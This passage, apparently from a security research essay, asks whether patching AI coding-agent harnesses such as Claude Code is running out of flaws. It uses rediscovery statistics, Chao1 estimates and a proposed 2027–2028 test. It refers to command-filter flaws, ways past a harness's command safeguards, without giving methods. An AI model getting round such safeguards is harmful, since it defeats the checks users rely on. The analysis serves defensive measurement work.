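A harness released in 2025 can't have flaws that old, and the average age of its newly found flaws will tend to rise at first simply because the product is getting older. It is better to compare the age of the flaws with the age of the code. If 30% of the code is more than a year old and 30% of newly found flaws are too, people are finding as many flaws per line in the old code as in the new. If only 5% of newly found flaws are that old, people have probably removed most of the old flaws that their tools can find.

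### Fixes followed by a flaw with the same cause

This measure is the most direct test of enumerative patching, but the result depends on how broadly one defines a cause. For Claude Code, a broad definition gave 20 of 29 CVEs, while a narrow one gave two clear repeats. Researchers should write down their definitions before looking at the results, and count failed fixes separately from repeats of the same mistake elsewhere in the program. Li and Paxson's estimate that about 7% of fixes were incomplete is a rough benchmark for the rate of failed fixes.

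Each fix also needs the same follow-up period, such as six months, because older fixes have had more time to fail. Even then, similar flaws may cluster partly because publicity about one leads people to search nearby code. In 2026, for example, a researcher reported a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag and said it belonged to the same family as an earlier one, Copy Fail (iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). Publicity about Copy Fail may explain why people found Dirty Frag so soon, but the fix for Copy Fail had still left Dirty Frag in place.

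### How often independent searchers find the same flaw

If separate teams keep reporting the same flaws, there may be few others left to find. Ecologists use this idea to estimate the number of species in a forest from how often each one turns up in their samples.

Suppose that researchers send in 100 reports about one version of a harness. The reports cover 70 distinct flaws, of which 55 appear once, 5 appear twice and 10 appear more often. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report describes a new flaw is the number of flaws seen once, f<sub>1</sub>, divided by the number of reports, n:

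f<sub>1</sub>/n = 55/100 = 55%

Of the 100 reports, 55 describe a flaw that no other report covers, so each of those 55 would have been new to someone who had only the other 99.

The Chao1 formula estimates the total number of flaws. It uses S, the number of distinct flaws found so far, and f<sub>2</sub>, the number seen exactly twice:

S + f<sub>1</sub>²/(2f<sub>2</sub>) = 70 + 55²/(2 × 5) ≈ 372

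So about 300 flaws would remain, and probably more, because Chao1 gives a minimum. Suppose that flaw i turns up λ<sub>i</sub> times on average in a search of this size. If reports arrive independently, the expected numbers of flaws seen zero times, once and twice are

f<sub>0</sub> = Σ e<sup>−λ<sub>i</sub></sup>,  f<sub>1</sub> = Σ λ<sub>i</sub>e<sup>−λ<sub>i</sub></sup>  and  f<sub>2</sub> = ½ Σ λ<sub>i</sub>²e<sup>−λ<sub>i</sub></sup>

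The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that f<sub>1</sub>² can't exceed f<sub>0</sub> × 2f<sub>2</sub>, so the number of unseen flaws, f<sub>0</sub>, is at least f<sub>1</sub>²/(2f<sub>2</sub>). It equals that minimum only if every flaw is equally easy to find.

The estimate is also sensitive to chance. If 3 flaws had appeared twice instead of 5, with the other figures unchanged, the estimate would have been 574, and with 8 it would have been 259.

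### Species estimates in software testing

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these formulas to fuzzing. Each test input counts as an animal, and each path that an input takes through the program counts as a species. In one example, he ran a popular fuzzer on a library that reads JPEG images:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
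| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

After a day, the fuzzer needed about 1.3 million inputs to find each new path, so Böhme suggests that a tester should probably stop. The fuzzer ran for a week without finding a crash. The library may still have flaws, but the Good–Turing figure puts an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal one. The limit covers only flaws that this fuzzer can reach and recognise.

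In the same example, the 12-hour figures imply a total of about 6,370 paths, but after a week the estimate was 5,408. The earlier estimate should have been a minimum, but it was probably almost 1,000 too high. A likely reason is that the fuzzer builds on its latest discoveries, so the chance of reaching a given path changes during the search. An AI agent that follows up promising leads would cause the same problem. Even so, over more than eight months of total fuzzing time on six programs, Böhme found that the estimates had fairly low bias and improved as the fuzzer tried more inputs.

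### Rediscovery before AI search

Three earlier studies measured how often different people find the same flaw:

| Study | Flaws studied | What counted as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 credited flaws in Microsoft's bulletins, 2002 to 2004 | Microsoft credited two or more independent finders | 7.7% |
| RAND | 207 flaws and attacks that a private group held, 2002 to 2016 | The flaw became public | 0.9% in 90 days, 5.7% in a year, 40% over 14 years |
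| Herr and colleagues | 2,679 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, 2009 to 2017 | Different people reported the same flaw | 12.7% |

The RAND figures come from Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, and the last row comes from Herr, Schneier and Morris's *Taking Stock* (2017).

The rates differ mainly because the studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted every case in which two parties reported the same flaw. RAND started with flaws that one skilled group had kept for use in attacks, and counted only those that later became public. If another attacker found one and kept it secret, RAND had no way to know. hboeck, a security blogger, therefore argues that the data can't show how often all outside parties find the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also says that RAND's sample was small and may have been unusual.

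The rate of repeat reports also depends on how long flaws stay unpatched. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so Ozment could count repeats only until then, as could Herr and colleagues. Microsoft took between 43 and 758 days to patch the flaws that Ozment counted as rediscovered, but an open-source project may take only a week. The rate also depends on record-keeping. OpenSSL's rate was just 3.5%, but its records credited only one of the two groups that had independently found Heartbleed.

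Quick patching can make the supply of flaws look endless, because it removes flaws before a second person can report them. In Herr and colleagues' data for Chrome, about 1,600 serious flaws were reported once and about 156 twice. From these counts, the Chao1 formula would estimate a total of around 10,000. That figure is far too unreliable to use, because Google was removing flaws and adding new ones throughout the eight years of data. For such formulas to work properly, separate teams should search an unchanged copy of one release while the maker fixes the live version as usual.

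### More duplicates in 2026

Duplicate reports seem to have become much more common since AI got better at finding bugs. In a mailing-list thread called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people report "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once. Greg KH (2026), a Linux kernel maintainer, wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix.

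Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the Linux kernel's security reports, as saying that they had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and that most were correct. Tarreau was also now seeing duplicates every day, which he said had "never happened before". Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that he had seen the same flaw reported several days in a row.

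The overlap in findings is poor evidence that the kernel is running out of flaws, because its developers were also fixing far more CVEs per release than before. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, blamed the overlap on "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*.

The kernel project has since started requiring people to report AI-found bugs publicly (Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*). This should save maintainers time, but it will make overlap between reports harder to measure. People who see a public report have no reason to send another, and those who still send one may not have found the flaw independently.

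### Shared blind spots

Similar AI models may also miss the same flaws, and overlap between their findings then makes a search look more complete than it is. Suppose a harness has 300 flaws and current models can recognise only 100 of them. Ten teams using those models find 90, most of them several times. Chao1 then estimates a total of about 100, so the search looks 90% complete when it has found only 30% of the flaws.

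A different kind of searcher can help show how many flaws the first one missed. Suppose an AI has found 90 flaws, and human experts who haven't seen its results find 20. If 6 of those 20 are among the AI's 90, the AI has probably found about 30% of all the flaws, which implies a total of about 300 (90/0.3). The true total may be higher, because people and AI models both tend to find the easy flaws first.

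### Forecasts for a harness

Public CVE records allow a rough test of whether patching is converging. In Claude Code's first year of CVEs, nine were command-filter flaws, which involve judging a command by its text, and about seven were ordinary coding errors. If flaws are running out, both numbers should fall by more than half in the year to 30 June 2027. If patching never catches up, neither should fall much. If which flaws persist depends on the harness's design, ordinary errors should become rarer, but command-filter flaws should continue unless Anthropic changes how the harness judges commands. The numbers are small, and a change in how Anthropic assigns CVEs could make the two years hard to compare.

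A better test would need a harness maker's cooperation. On 1 January 2027, the maker saves a copy of the current release. Three teams search it separately with fixed budgets: one using an AI model, one using another company's model, and one made up of human experts. A year later, they search the release of 1 January 2028 with the same methods and budgets. The first team also searches the saved copy again, using the best model then available. All results are due by 31 March 2028.

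| Measure | If flaws are running out | If patching never catches up | If design decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws the original methods find in the 2028 release, compared with 2027 | Less than a quarter as many | More than half as many | Less than a quarter, but only in redesigned classes |
| Additional flaws the new model finds in the 2027 copy | Under 10% of the number already known | Over 50% | Few ordinary errors, but many ways past command filters |
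| Share of flaws in the 2028 release that are over a year old | Less than half the share of code that old | At least the share of code that old | Nearly all in redesigned classes |
| Fixes from January to June 2027 followed within six months by a flaw with the same cause | Under 10% | Over 10%, even for ordinary errors | Over 30% for command filters, under 10% in redesigned classes |
| Chance that the next report on the 2028 release is new, with all teams' reports combined | Under 20% | Over 50% | Under 20% for ordinary errors, over 50% for command filters |

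The thresholds are judgements, but the simple equation gives some support for the first one. In the earlier example of improved search, discoveries fell from 50 a month to 9 within a year. A harness that changes quickly could match that decline only if its maker also caught most new flaws before release.

Searching with a newer model is the best way to tell whether Holley's view or the opposite one is right, because both views are consistent with the original model finding fewer flaws over time.

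The teams would need to find enough flaws to distinguish a real change from chance. If nothing had changed, a difference as large as 20 flaws against 10 would still occur about one time in ten, and one as large as 40 against 20 about one time in 70. Claude Code's 29 CVEs are too few to split into classes this way, so the maker would have to count every confirmed flaw, including those that never get a CVE.
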